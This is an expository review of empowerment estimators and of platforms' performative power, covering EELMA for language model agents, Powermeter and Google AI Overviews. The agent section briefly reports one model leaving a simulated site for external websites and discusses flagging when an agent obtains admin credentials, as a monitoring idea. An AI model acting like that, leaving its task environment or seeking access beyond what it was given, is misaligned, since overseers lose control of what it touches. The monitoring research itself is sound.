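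All these methods need a model of the outcomes. When the sensor is a camera, a good model is hard to build and there are too many possible states to list, since even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. Mohamed and Rezende avoided both problems by inferring the action from the outcome, using Barber and Agakov's bound.

Read in this direction, the mutual information is I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S). The second term requires p(a|s), the true probability of each action given the outcome, which is usually unknown. Suppose we replace it with a guess q(a|s), called a decoder. On average, a wrong guess assigns a lower log-probability to the actions actually taken than the true probabilities would. Therefore

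I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|s)],

where E is the average over actions and their outcomes. The shortfall is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between p(a|s) and q(a|s), so the bound is exact when the decoder is right.

In the door example with equal weights, an open door always means that the agent pushed, and a closed door means a push with probability one third. A decoder that uses these probabilities gives the correct 0.311 bits. One that gives a push probability one half when the door is closed yields 0.25 bits. An overconfident decoder that lowers that probability to 1% yields −0.67 bits, which is still a valid lower bound but not a useful one.

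Estimating the average in the bound requires only examples of actions and their results, which an agent collects as it acts. Mohamed and Rezende alternated between training a neural network as the decoder and adjusting the distribution over actions to raise the bound. They compared the result with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in small mazes where both methods were feasible. The peaks of empowerment were in the same places, and in a maze of two rooms the correlation between the exact and estimated scores was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. This is good evidence that the method can rank states in a maze, but it doesn't show how loose the bound is in worlds too large for an exact calculation. In those worlds, a low score may mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor.

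Many recent estimators instead train a network to pick out the true later state from among a number of decoys. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) derives this estimator, called InfoNCE, from Barber and Agakov's bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 256 candidates it is at most 8 bits. *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) notes that a network too simple to score the candidates well loosens the bound further.

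A better estimator wouldn't remove the ceiling. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) cites a proof that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information. Certifying 20 bits this way would take on the order of a million samples. Further assumptions about the system can reduce that number, but those assumptions may be wrong.

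Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used a simpler method. They trained one network to predict the next sensor reading from the current one, and another to predict it from the current reading and the action. If knowing the action improves the prediction, the action carries information about what happens next. But the difference between two imperfect predictions is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that information, and its link to empowerment depends on both networks being about equally far from the best possible prediction.

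### Language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted these ideas to language models that browse websites and use software tools. Text poses a particular problem because the same situation can have many descriptions. A program that counts outcomes would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Their method, EELMA, addresses this by first converting each text into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.

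It then trains two scores with InfoNCE. One approximates log [P(s*|s,a) / P(s*)], which compares the probability of a later state s* after state s and action a with its overall probability. The other leaves out the action and approximates log [P(s*|s) / P(s*)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(s*) and leaves log [P(s*|s,a) / P(s*|s)], whose average is the mutual information between the action and the later state. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

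This average weights each action by how often the agent chose it. EELMA therefore estimates effective empowerment, the mutual information under the agent's own policy, and omits the maximisation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment proper. Large-scale work commonly omits the maximisation. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) knew of no method that maximises empowerment proper at scale in continuous, high-dimensional worlds.

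Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on two text games in which they could also count outcomes directly: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks on three rods, which has 81 possible arrangements. EELMA's scores for individual states had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the direct counts. When a language model reworded the descriptions, the typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

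The puzzle result is less certain than these figures make it look. In a separate comparison of averages, the true value for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.295 bits, but EELMA's estimate from reworded descriptions was 0.025. An average that is 0.27 bits too low is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13 bits, unless the two comparisons weighted the states differently or came from different runs. On the grid, the estimate was close, at 0.155 bits compared with a true value of 0.134.

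They then tested whether agents with higher scores also did better at their tasks, using models from 2024 and 2025. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between score and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but the shopping site showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

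Some of the high scores had little to do with competence. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated Reddit for external websites in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. On a customer-service test where all the models did very badly, the smaller ones scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. In both cases the actions affected what the agent saw next, so the estimates may be roughly right as measures of influence, even though they are bad measures of skill.

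The most suggestive test for safety monitoring used a website where the agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's tools. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's estimates averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. EELMA was given no information that logging in was important, so it might help flag moments when an agent gains access to something new. But mutual information is never negative, so the estimate for invalid details must be wrong by at least 0.094 bits, about a quarter of the gap between the two averages.

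## Performative power as a distance from the status quo

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of people who deal with the firm, and |U| is their number. For each person u, z(u) is that person's data under the algorithm now in use, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f instead. F is the set of actions the firm can take, dist is a distance between two versions of a person's data, and E averages over any randomness in the person's behavior. The supremum, sup, is the largest value that any action in F reaches or comes arbitrarily close to.

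Suppose a video platform has three viewers, and we record how many minutes of political videos each watches per day. The platform could promote these videos to everyone, or it could recommend more of them to light viewers and fewer to heavy ones.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Average watch time | Average distance from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Promote to everyone | 18 | 38 | 58 | 38 | 8 |
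| Even out | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 13.3 |

If these are the only two actions, the platform's performative power is 13.3 minutes. The action that gives this figure does not change average watch time. Since P is the largest value over all the actions, an experiment with any one of them gives a lower bound on P.

Randomness in people's choices can make a platform seem to have power it lacks. A viewer might pick one of two videos by tossing a coin, whatever the platform does. If we record the pick and treat the two potential outcomes as separate tosses, they differ half the time, and the platform seems to have power over someone it doesn't influence. Recording the viewer's probability of picking each video avoids this, because the probabilities stay the same whatever the platform does. Hardt and colleagues record probabilities when they study the order in which a platform displays its content.

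P measures change from the algorithm now in use, so it leaves out whatever that algorithm has already done to people. Suppose that, on the bridge whose traffic depends on a published forecast, 65% of drivers would turn up if nobody published one. A service that publishes 50% every day, and so brings 50% of drivers, is already keeping 15 drivers in a hundred away. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen applies the term to scientific predictions and models, but he measures from what would happen without any prediction, which would include those 15. Investigators can observe the status quo, but he admits that his baseline is hard to estimate.

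### Four choices

The formula gives a number only after an investigator has chosen a population, the data to record, a distance and an action set. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a video platform that recommends channels based on the revenue it predicts they will generate.

An investigator might worry that the platform draws viewers toward radical content. The population is the viewers, the data are the minutes each one spends on such content, and the distance is the difference in minutes. The action set contains the recommendation algorithms the platform could deploy. P is the largest average change in viewing time that any of these algorithms could cause, in minutes per viewer.

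The same platform also influences video creators, who adjust the length, type and description of their videos to rank higher. Here the population is the creators and the data are the features of their channels. The distance is harder to choose because it requires deciding how a longer video compares with a new topic. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effort and expense of making the change if the concern is the burden on creators, and the harm to viewers if the concern is what viewers end up seeing. A sensational title takes a creator almost no effort or money but may matter a good deal to viewers, so the two distances could give very different results for the same change.

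P is an average, so it depends on which population is measured. If the platform can change the watch time of one viewer in ten by an hour a day and has no effect on anyone else, its power is 60 minutes over that group and 6 minutes over all viewers. Adding actions can raise P but cannot lower it. If closing down counts as an action, the platform's power over the three viewers rises from 13.3 to 30 minutes, because closing down would cut their watch time to zero.

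Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe performative power as "a family of definitions" whose meaning in any given case comes from the four choices. This freedom could let each side in a dispute pick the number it likes. For their own study of Google, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose conservative changes that a search engine could plausibly make. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to make the choices in a given market, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the legal relevance of the result depends on those choices.

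On this reply, a firm has no single performative power, and one can compare two firms only after making the same choices for both. These choices are easier when an investigator looks back at something a firm has done, because the accusation largely determines them. In the Google Shopping case, the action was the disputed update to the search algorithm, and the relevant data were clicks. When the question is what a platform might do in future, there is no accusation to work from, and the action set is open to argument.

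### Learning and steering

A platform can predict watch time more accurately by fitting its model better to what people already watch. It can also change what people make and watch so that their behavior is easier to predict, for example by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike. Hardt and colleagues call the first method learning and the second steering.

Write R(φ, θ) for the average loss, or prediction error, of model θ on the data that people produce while model φ is in use. What matters to the firm after it deploys θ is R(θ, θ), which researchers call the performative risk, PR(θ). For any earlier model φ,

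PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Learning reduces the first term, which the firm can calculate from past data. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the population's reaction. A firm that steers also takes this change into account, so it has to know how people would react to models it hasn't yet deployed. That requires experiments or a model of their behaviour.

Proposition 1 in the paper limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model with the lowest loss on past data, and θ_PO the model with the lowest performative risk. Then

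PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit of distance. P must cover every model the firm could choose and all the data that enter the loss, so a figure for one genre's watch time would not be enough.

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving each person's record to its value under another model turns the present data into that model's data, and the records move by at most P on average. Every model therefore produces data within P of the present data, and any two models produce data within 2P of each other. Exchanging one model's data for another's changes the loss of any fixed model by at most 2LP.

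The learned model's loss on the data it produces differs by at most 2LP from its loss on the past data the firm trained it on. The learned model has the lowest loss on the past data, so the steering model can't do better there. The steering model's loss on the past data differs by at most another 2LP from its loss on the data it produces. The learned model's loss is therefore at most 4LP higher than the steering model's when each is measured on the data it produces. If the firm trained on data from the model now in use, each difference is at most LP, and the bound falls to 2LP.

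The bridge example shows how loose the bound can be. The share of drivers who turn up is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast. Suppose the service has been publishing 80%, so that 32% turn up, and that it can publish anything from 20% to 80%. If the data are the share and the loss is the absolute error, L equals 1. A service that learns from its records will publish 32%, which brings 61% of drivers to the bridge, an error of 29 points. A service that allows for drivers' reaction to the forecast will publish 50% and make no error. Performative power is 36 points, because a forecast of 20% would raise the share from 32% to 68%. The bound on the gain from steering is then 144 points, or 72 with the smaller factor, while the gain is 29.

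The result is more useful when P is small. If the share were 50% minus a hundredth of the forecast, P would be 0.6 points and steering could improve the error by at most 2.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. Such a firm can only make the best of current conditions. A firm with a large P resembles a price maker, but it may still gain nothing from steering, because the changes it can cause in people might not affect its loss.

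### A monopoly and people who adapt

Hardt and colleagues use a simple market model called strategic classification to study what gives a firm performative power. In the model, a firm accepts or rejects people according to their features, and people who know the rule change their features to gain acceptance if they would gain more from being accepted than they would lose by changing.

Let acceptance be worth γ to a person and the best alternative elsewhere be worth β. Nobody will spend more than the surplus Δγ = γ − β to get accepted, or anything at all if the alternative is better. In the case of a monopoly, the power of the firm satisfies

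P ≤ 2LΔγ.

This L differs from the one in Proposition 1. It is the largest ratio of distance to cost, meaning the farthest a person's recorded features can move per unit of money or effort.

Suppose a platform promotes videos according to their length, and a creator loses €1 for each minute she adds to or cuts from the length she would otherwise choose. Promotion is worth €10 to her and the alternative €4, so she will add or cut up to six minutes. If we measure distance in minutes, L is one minute per euro and P is at most 12 minutes. The factor of 2 arises because the present rule may already have led a creator to cut six minutes, and a new one may lead her to add six. If the alternative were also worth €10, the platform would have no power over video length, even as a monopoly.

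A single rule for everyone usually falls short of the maximum. Suppose three creators would naturally make videos of 10, 16 and 22 minutes, and the platform currently promotes all of them at those lengths. Whatever minimum length it sets, at most one creator will both need to lengthen her videos and be able to. A minimum of 16 minutes, for instance, makes the first creator add 6 minutes and leaves the other two unchanged. The average change is 2 minutes, and no other minimum gives a higher average.

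With a separate rule for each creator, the platform could require 16, 22 and 28 minutes, and all three would move by six minutes. If the platform had previously held them to 4, 10 and 16 minutes, each would move by 12, which is the full 2LΔγ. Hardt and colleagues prove that personalisation always moves people as far as their budgets allow. In their construction, the firm finds the point within each person's budget that is farthest from their present data, and accepts the person only there. This requires that the firm can use any rule, and that each person has an identity that the firm can see and the person can't change.

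Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in their survey that the model assumes perfectly rational people who all know the rule, and that it predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't match what researchers observe. They treat the results as a check that performative power grows with personalisation and shrinks with outside options, as an economist would expect. The definition of P doesn't rely on the model, so evidence against rational adaptation would weaken this check but wouldn't affect a measurement of clicks or watch time.

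### Power and harm

Performative power is a distance, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. A platform that could cut the time people spend on gambling videos by ten minutes has the same performative power as one that could raise it by ten. Hardt and colleagues accept that power and harm are separate concepts and that inferring harm from power takes further argument. They propose using P to flag markets that deserve investigation, since it corresponds to a "potential for harm to users".

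An analyst can make the link closer by recording features people care about, using a distance that reflects their interests, and including only actions the firm would take. Hardt and colleagues do this for a monopoly that accepts everyone above a threshold, using the cost of a change as the distance.

On the video platform, suppose that longer videos are more likely to suit the audience, and that videos naturally 20 minutes long are as likely to suit it as not. A platform that learns from videos made before anyone adapted to its rule will promote everything of at least 20 minutes. Creators who naturally make videos of 14 to 20 minutes then pad them to qualify, although most of those videos don't suit the audience. A platform that steers sets the minimum at 26 minutes. Only creators with a natural length of 20 minutes or more can afford to reach it, so the platform promotes just the videos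 it wanted. Creators with a natural length between 20 and 26 minutes must now pay to pad videos that were already good enough. A creator at exactly 20 minutes spends the whole €6 and ends up no better off than with the alternative.

In this example, the firm's gain comes with a loss to the people it steers. Van Basshuysen argues that great power over outcomes becomes a problem when the predictions or findings that have it are poor, but is not a problem in itself, at least for science. He cites a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of GDP goes with negative growth. Governments used it to justify austerity before Thomas Herndon and co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. An accurate finding with the same influence would have had just as much performative power, so P alone can't distinguish accurate findings from flawed ones.

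### Competing firms

Competition lowers P even if customers never shop around. If people choose among five similar firms at random and stay where they are, one firm's change reaches only a fifth of them, so that firm's power is at most a fifth of a monopoly's. If the five firms coordinate their changes, perhaps because the same investors own them all, together they have the monopoly's power. Measuring P directly doesn't require a complete list of competitors, because their effect already shows in how people respond.

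Hardt and colleagues obtain a more striking result for two firms whose services are perfect substitutes. At equilibrium, each has a performative power of exactly zero. The proof depends on a long list of assumptions:

- Each person has one feature that matters, and each firm accepts everyone at or above a threshold.
- Acceptance is worth the same at both firms. People know both thresholds, choose the firm that leaves them better off, and can switch freely. If they are indifferent they go to the firm with the lower threshold, or pick at random if the thresholds are equal.
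- The cost of changing the feature varies continuously, increases with the size of the change, and has no upper limit for increases. Changing the feature doesn't make a person any more suitable.
- People's original features follow a continuous distribution over the whole range. The share of suitable people rises steadily with the feature, from near zero to near one.
- A firm gains a fixed amount from each suitable person it accepts, loses the same amount on each unsuitable one, and gets nothing from those it rejects.
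- Both firms use the same threshold, and neither could earn more by changing its own while the other's stays the same.
- The action set contains only thresholds at which the firm would not make a loss, given its rival's present threshold.
- The recorded data are people's features, and the ratio L of distance to cost is finite.

For example, suppose two platforms both promote videos of at least 20 minutes. Promotion is worth €6 on either, and each minute of padding again costs €1. At equilibrium, exactly half of the creators they promote are suitable, so both platforms earn nothing. If one raises its minimum to 22 minutes, all its creators move to the other and keep making the same videos, because the minimum there is still 20. If it lowers the minimum to 19 minutes, it attracts every creator, including some who couldn't previously afford to qualify. Most of these newcomers are unsuitable,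 so the platform makes a loss and the action is outside the set. No permitted action changes the length of anyone's videos.

Creators can still bear a burden when performative power is zero. Those whose videos would naturally run between 14 and 20 minutes still pad them, at a cost of up to €6 each, and neither platform can change this with any action in its set.

The theorem depends heavily on the restriction to actions that don't lose money. Suppose 30% of creators have natural lengths between 14 and 19 minutes and another 5% between 13 and 14. Lowering the minimum to 19 would shorten the first group's videos by one minute and lengthen the second group's by at least five. If the action set included that one loss-making action, P would be at least 0.55 minutes. Hardt and colleagues call the restriction natural, and they claim only that competition can bring performative power to zero in the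 published version of their paper. The restriction is reasonable for a firm that has to cover its costs, but young platforms often run at a loss for years to win users, and their power would be greater than the theorem implies. The restriction also requires an investigator to know what the firm earns from each action, which weakens one advantage of the measure, that it otherwise doesn't depend on the firm's objectives.

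The choice of data matters just as much. Suppose we record which platform each creator uses and count a switch as a distance of 1. A platform that raises its minimum video length then drives away all its creators, who are half of the total, so its power is at least 0.5. It would be odd to call the ability to lose all its customers market power, so features are the better data to record here. But the example assumes that creators lose nothing by switching. If a creator would lose her followers, a platform could raise its minimum somewhat before she left, and her videos would get longer.

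## How performative power is estimated

An investigator cannot try out every algorithm that a platform might deploy, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the platform's performative power, P. A large effect therefore shows that the platform is powerful, but finding no effect doesn't show that it is weak, because some untested action might still have a large one. It therefore makes sense to test actions that probably matter and that the platform could easily take, such as swapping two items on a page.

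### Swapping two items

Hardt and colleagues use such swaps to derive a bound on performative power, a method they call discrete display design. In the simplest case, a platform has two display slots. It scores every item for each viewer and fills the slots with the two highest-scoring items, in order. For each viewer, the investigator lists the probability of choosing each item and the probability of choosing nothing. The distance between two such lists is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities.

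The action set contains every scoring rule that changes no score by more than δ, the largest current gap between any viewer's top two scores. Suppose the platform scores video A at 0.9 and video B at 0.7 for one viewer, and no other viewer has a larger gap. Then δ is 0.2, and the set includes a rule that lowers A to 0.75 and raises B to 0.85. At least one rule in the set reverses the top two items for every viewer. Because the score changes are small, a platform would find it hard to argue that this action is unrealistic.

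P is at least the average distance caused by that swap. That distance is at least the change in the average probability of choosing the item that used to be on top, which is called the causal effect of position. It is in fact at least twice this effect, because each viewer's probabilities add up to 1. The other options gain whatever probability the top item loses, and the distance adds the loss and the gains together.

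Researchers usually measure the effect of position one viewer at a time, whereas P concerns a change for everyone. To connect the two, Hardt and colleagues assume no interference, meaning that a viewer's choice depends only on what the platform shows that viewer. This is plausible for search advertisements, because someone looking for a plumber rarely knows which advertisements other people saw, but less plausible for videos that people send to their friends.

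The assumption lets an investigator reuse existing studies. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. A score decides which advertisement gets the first slot, so Narayanan and Kalyanam estimated the effect of position from cases where the competing advertisements had nearly equal scores. An advertisement received 0.0048 more clicks per impression in the first slot than in the second. Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that performative power is at least 0.0048.

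That is only about one click in 200 searches, but it is 21% of the average click rate for advertisements in the second slot, which was 0.0233 clicks per impression. An advertiser will care about the 21%, while the 0.0048 better describes how much the swap changes what users do. The estimate comes from close contests, and swapping a strong advertisement with a much weaker one might have a different effect.

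### The Powermeter experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that outsiders can run such an experiment without a search engine's cooperation. Their Chrome extension, Powermeter, rearranged the pages participants saw on Google and Bing. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page, found the results and advertisements in the page's code, picked an arrangement at random, and displayed the altered page. This took about 40 milliseconds, which is too short to notice. If the participant reloaded the page or repeated the search, the extension used the same arrangement.

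On Google, the researchers used seven arrangements of the page. One was the original, and three each swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The fifth hid the Shopping boxes, in which Google displays products, and the sixth hid the advertisements as well. The seventh hid both and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, the researchers used only the original page and the swap of the first two results.

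The extension could hide or move content but never added any. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of Google adding a Shopping box by comparing pages that had a box with pages from which they had removed one.

They recruited 85 people through personal contacts and email and collected 56,971 clicks from September 2023 to January 2024. They discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still conscious of taking part. They also discarded clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

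| Change on Google | Searches included | Share of clicks the result lost |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | All | 44% |
| First result moves to third place | All | 63% |
| Second result moves to third place | All | 39% |
| Google adds a Shopping box | Those with a box | 23% |
| Google adds a box and advertisements | Those with a box | 44% |
| Google adds a box and moves the first result to second place | Those with a box | 53% |
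| Google adds a box and advertisements and moves the first result to second place | Those with a box | 66% |

The first result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% when it moved down one place, and by 27 percentage points when it moved down two. If the recorded outcome is whether a click goes to that result, Google's performative power over these participants was at least 0.27.

Whichever link the extension put on top got the most clicks. But the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in that position than the second or third result, so people were responding to relevance as well as position.

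The 66% estimate rests on much less data than the estimates for the other demotions. Only 3.2% of the clicks came from pages with a Shopping box, which is roughly 1,460 clicks, or about 200 per arrangement if all seven were equally common. The corresponding drop of 25 percentage points is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. With 200 clicks in each group, the margin of error would be about 8 points, and larger if a few participants supplied most of the clicks.

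The participants were also a convenience sample, not chosen to represent search users in general. On average each contributed more than 500 clicks, so the habits of a few people could affect the results. The European Commission found a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a demotion of two places, which is reassuring. The Bing results are much weaker evidence because they come from only about 600 searches. The effect of the swap looked even larger there than on Google, but the researchers advise caution.

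The extension sent data only when someone clicked, so the 43% and 24% are shares of clicks and exclude searches that ended without one. If a worse arrangement made some people give up, Powermeter would not have recorded this.

The researchers kept their changes small so that people wouldn't alter how they searched. The Commission's investigation had run into this problem, and its experiment on Bing had to end after a week. Feedback from an initial test of Powermeter gave no sign that participants noticed the changes.

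### From clicks to the Google Shopping case

In the Google Shopping case, a Google update pushed rival comparison sites down the ordinary results, often by several places, and Google displayed its own shopping service in eye-catching boxes that rivals could not use. Because the case involved both practices, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested demotions and boxes together.

A comparison site also has visitors who don't come from Google, so the loss of clicks on the search page is only part of the calculation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the rest with a thought experiment. Suppose that 80% of a site's referrals come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Take the 66% loss for the first result, and assume that the average loss over the top two is a fifth smaller, or 53%. Google could then redirect

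0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic.

The first figure is realistic, since the Commission's decision reports that up to 82% of traffic to comparison sites came through Google. The 70% and the reduction by a fifth are assumptions. Replacing the 66% with the 44% for a simple demotion by one place would lower the result from 30% to 20%. The multiplication also treats every click lost on Google as a visit lost to the site. If a quarter of the people who no longer clicked typed in the site's address instead, the 30% would fall to 22%. But many of the actual demotions were larger than one place. The 30% illustrates how to combine the pieces, but I wouldn't treat it as an estimate of what Google did to any particular site.

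### Search pages with AI answers

Powermeter's data predate AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google now places above many search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these summaries with a similar browser extension. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and followed each for two weeks. One group used Google as usual. For another group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

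Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when the extension removed it. The share of searches without any such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as would be expected if the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimates slightly, to a 39.8% reduction in clicks and a 34.5% increase in searches without a click.

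Google could remove the overviews itself, so the experiment gives another lower bound. Across all searches, including those that don't trigger an overview, removing the overviews raised outside clicks from 0.52 to 0.64 per search. Google's performative power over the number of outside clicks is therefore at least 0.12 per search for these participants. The bound is about twice as high if the population includes only searches that trigger an overview.

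The first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search when the overview was at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension removed the overview. This 48% loss is slightly larger than the one Powermeter found when a result was moved down one place, although the link was still the first ordinary result. Its share of all outside clicks was about 38% in both groups, so an extension that recorded only shares of clicks, as Powermeter did, would hardly have detected the overview's effect.

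Powermeter's 19 points may not apply to pages with an overview on top. The first result on such a page gets at most 12 clicks per hundred searches, so a demotion could not take away more than that. Measuring the effect of demotion on these pages would require repeating the swaps and counting searches that end without a click.

Less controlled comparisons also find fewer clicks when an overview appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows overviews for different kinds of questions. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by removing overviews at random. But their finding that only overviews at the top of the page reduce clicks has the same weakness, because Google chose where each overview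 appeared.

According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the European Commission and the UK's competition authority are examining Google's AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen see a possible parallel with the self-preferencing at issue in the Shopping case, since Google decides how prominently to display its own answers. They add that their experiment does not address market definition or establish an antitrust violation.

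### What averages leave out

All these experiments compare group averages, which miss individual changes that cancel out, so they give only a lower bound even for the action they test.

For Google's first result, let the outcome be 1 if a search leads to a click on it and 0 if not. The average outcome is 0.43 when the result is in first place and 0.24 when it is swapped into second. If every search that would lead to a click in second place would also do so in first, the swap changes the outcome of 19 searches in 100. If no search would lead to a click in both places, 43 searches in 100 lose their click and 24 gain one, for a total of 67 changes. The average distance for this swap could therefore be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.67, and the range can't be narrowed using the two click rates alone.

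Many of those changes could be pure chance, as with the viewer who picks a video by tossing a coin. If every search had Google's average click rates and its two potential outcomes were independent, the average distance would be

0.43 × 0.76 + 0.57 × 0.24 = 0.46,

more than twice the measured effect.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the click itself as the outcome in their theorem, so these chance changes count. Hardt and colleagues record probabilities instead, which seems to me the better choice, because users' indecision shouldn't count as the platform's power. The lower bound of 0.19 is valid with either choice, which is a good reason to report it rather than a guess at P.

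Probabilities don't help if an action moves people or websites in opposite directions. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its results with other researchers' finding that engagement rose on Reddit, which the AI summaries often cite. Averaging the effects over all websites would hide part of such a difference. An investigator can recover some of it by estimating the effect separately for each group of websites and averaging the absolute values.

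This only works if the groups are large. With 100 searches per arrangement and a click rate of about 50%, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of 5.6 percentage points. Dividing the data too finely could therefore make a harmless platform appear to have power, much as too few trials inflate an estimate of empowerment. Even with undivided data, testing many actions and reporting only the largest measured effect tends to overstate that effect.

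### How much data a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, start with the more basic question of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Their test assigns one of two predictions to each case at random, ignoring what a doctor or a model would have predicted, and then compares the outcomes with a standard chi-squared test. At the usual 5% significance level, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

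N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them.

For Powermeter's rates of 43% and 24%, the formula gives 48 searches per arrangement. For the two advertising slots, whose rates differ by 0.0048, it gives about 8,300 searches per slot. Tests with these sample sizes would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which the test statistic equals the significance threshold on average. Doubling the sample would raise the chance of detection to about 80%.

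If the sample is smaller than the required N, the test can't reliably distinguish a weak effect from none. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that can't be detected with a given sample size "regions of indistinguishability". These regions matter most where experiments are expensive or ethically doubtful. Few hospitals, for example, would randomly assign thousands of patients to curative or palliative care to test whether a prediction changes who survives.

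Gower-Winter and Krempl used data from the Japanese fashion site Zozotown, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that it showed up in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. A platform's predictions can thus be performative while its performative power is negligible. The women's result doesn't prove that position had no effect, especially since the test compares averages and could miss responses that cancel out.

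Platforms already produce much random variation in ordinary use. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and a recommendation system often chooses among several candidates partly by chance. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to use this variation without a purpose-built experiment. For each interaction, the platform has to log one item that it could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was compared with the one it showed. Each interaction then becomes an experiment on a single person, and an analyst can average over many of them.

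The method estimates the effect of content as the algorithm produces it, so if a chatbot's friendlier answers are also longer, the estimated effect of friendliness includes the effect of the extra length. A regulator with access to the logs could use this method instead of recruiting volunteers. However, the logs cover only content that the current algorithm sometimes shows, and a platform's performative power may come from actions it has never taken.

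### From a small test to a whole platform

Performative power concerns what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. Most experiments change it for a small group while everyone else continues to use the old one. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the resulting error as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*,

where ρ is the share of users who get the new algorithm, τ_exp(ρ) is the effect the experiment measures, and τ* is the effect of switching everyone and letting the platform settle down.

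Suppose a new ranking favours long videos. If 1% of viewers get it, creators have little reason to make more long videos, and those viewers watch 2 minutes more a day. If everyone gets it, creators make more good long videos, and viewing rises by 5 minutes a day. The bias of the 1% test is therefore −3 minutes. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, list other causes of bias. A video can't become popular if few people see it, and a new multiplayer game needs enough players at the same time. The new algorithm may also have to learn from data that the old one produced.

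The paper describes two examples from practice. A redesign of thumbnails, the small preview images in a feed, had no significant effect in tests before launch, but analyses after each of its two launches found an improvement. Changes to ranking algorithms showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. The paper gives no figures for either case, and comparisons before and after a launch are less reliable than randomised ones because other things may have changed at the same time. The examples make the bias plausible, but they don't show how large it usually is.

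Zheng and Zhao expect small tests to understate the effects of new algorithms in most cases, so the measured effects would still be valid lower bounds. But small tests can overstate effects when people compete for something scarce. If a shopping site shows 1% of its customers the best bargains first, those customers will buy far more of them, but if it does this for everybody, the bargains sell out just as before and the average customer gains nothing. A measured effect is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound, apart from sampling error, only if there is no interference.

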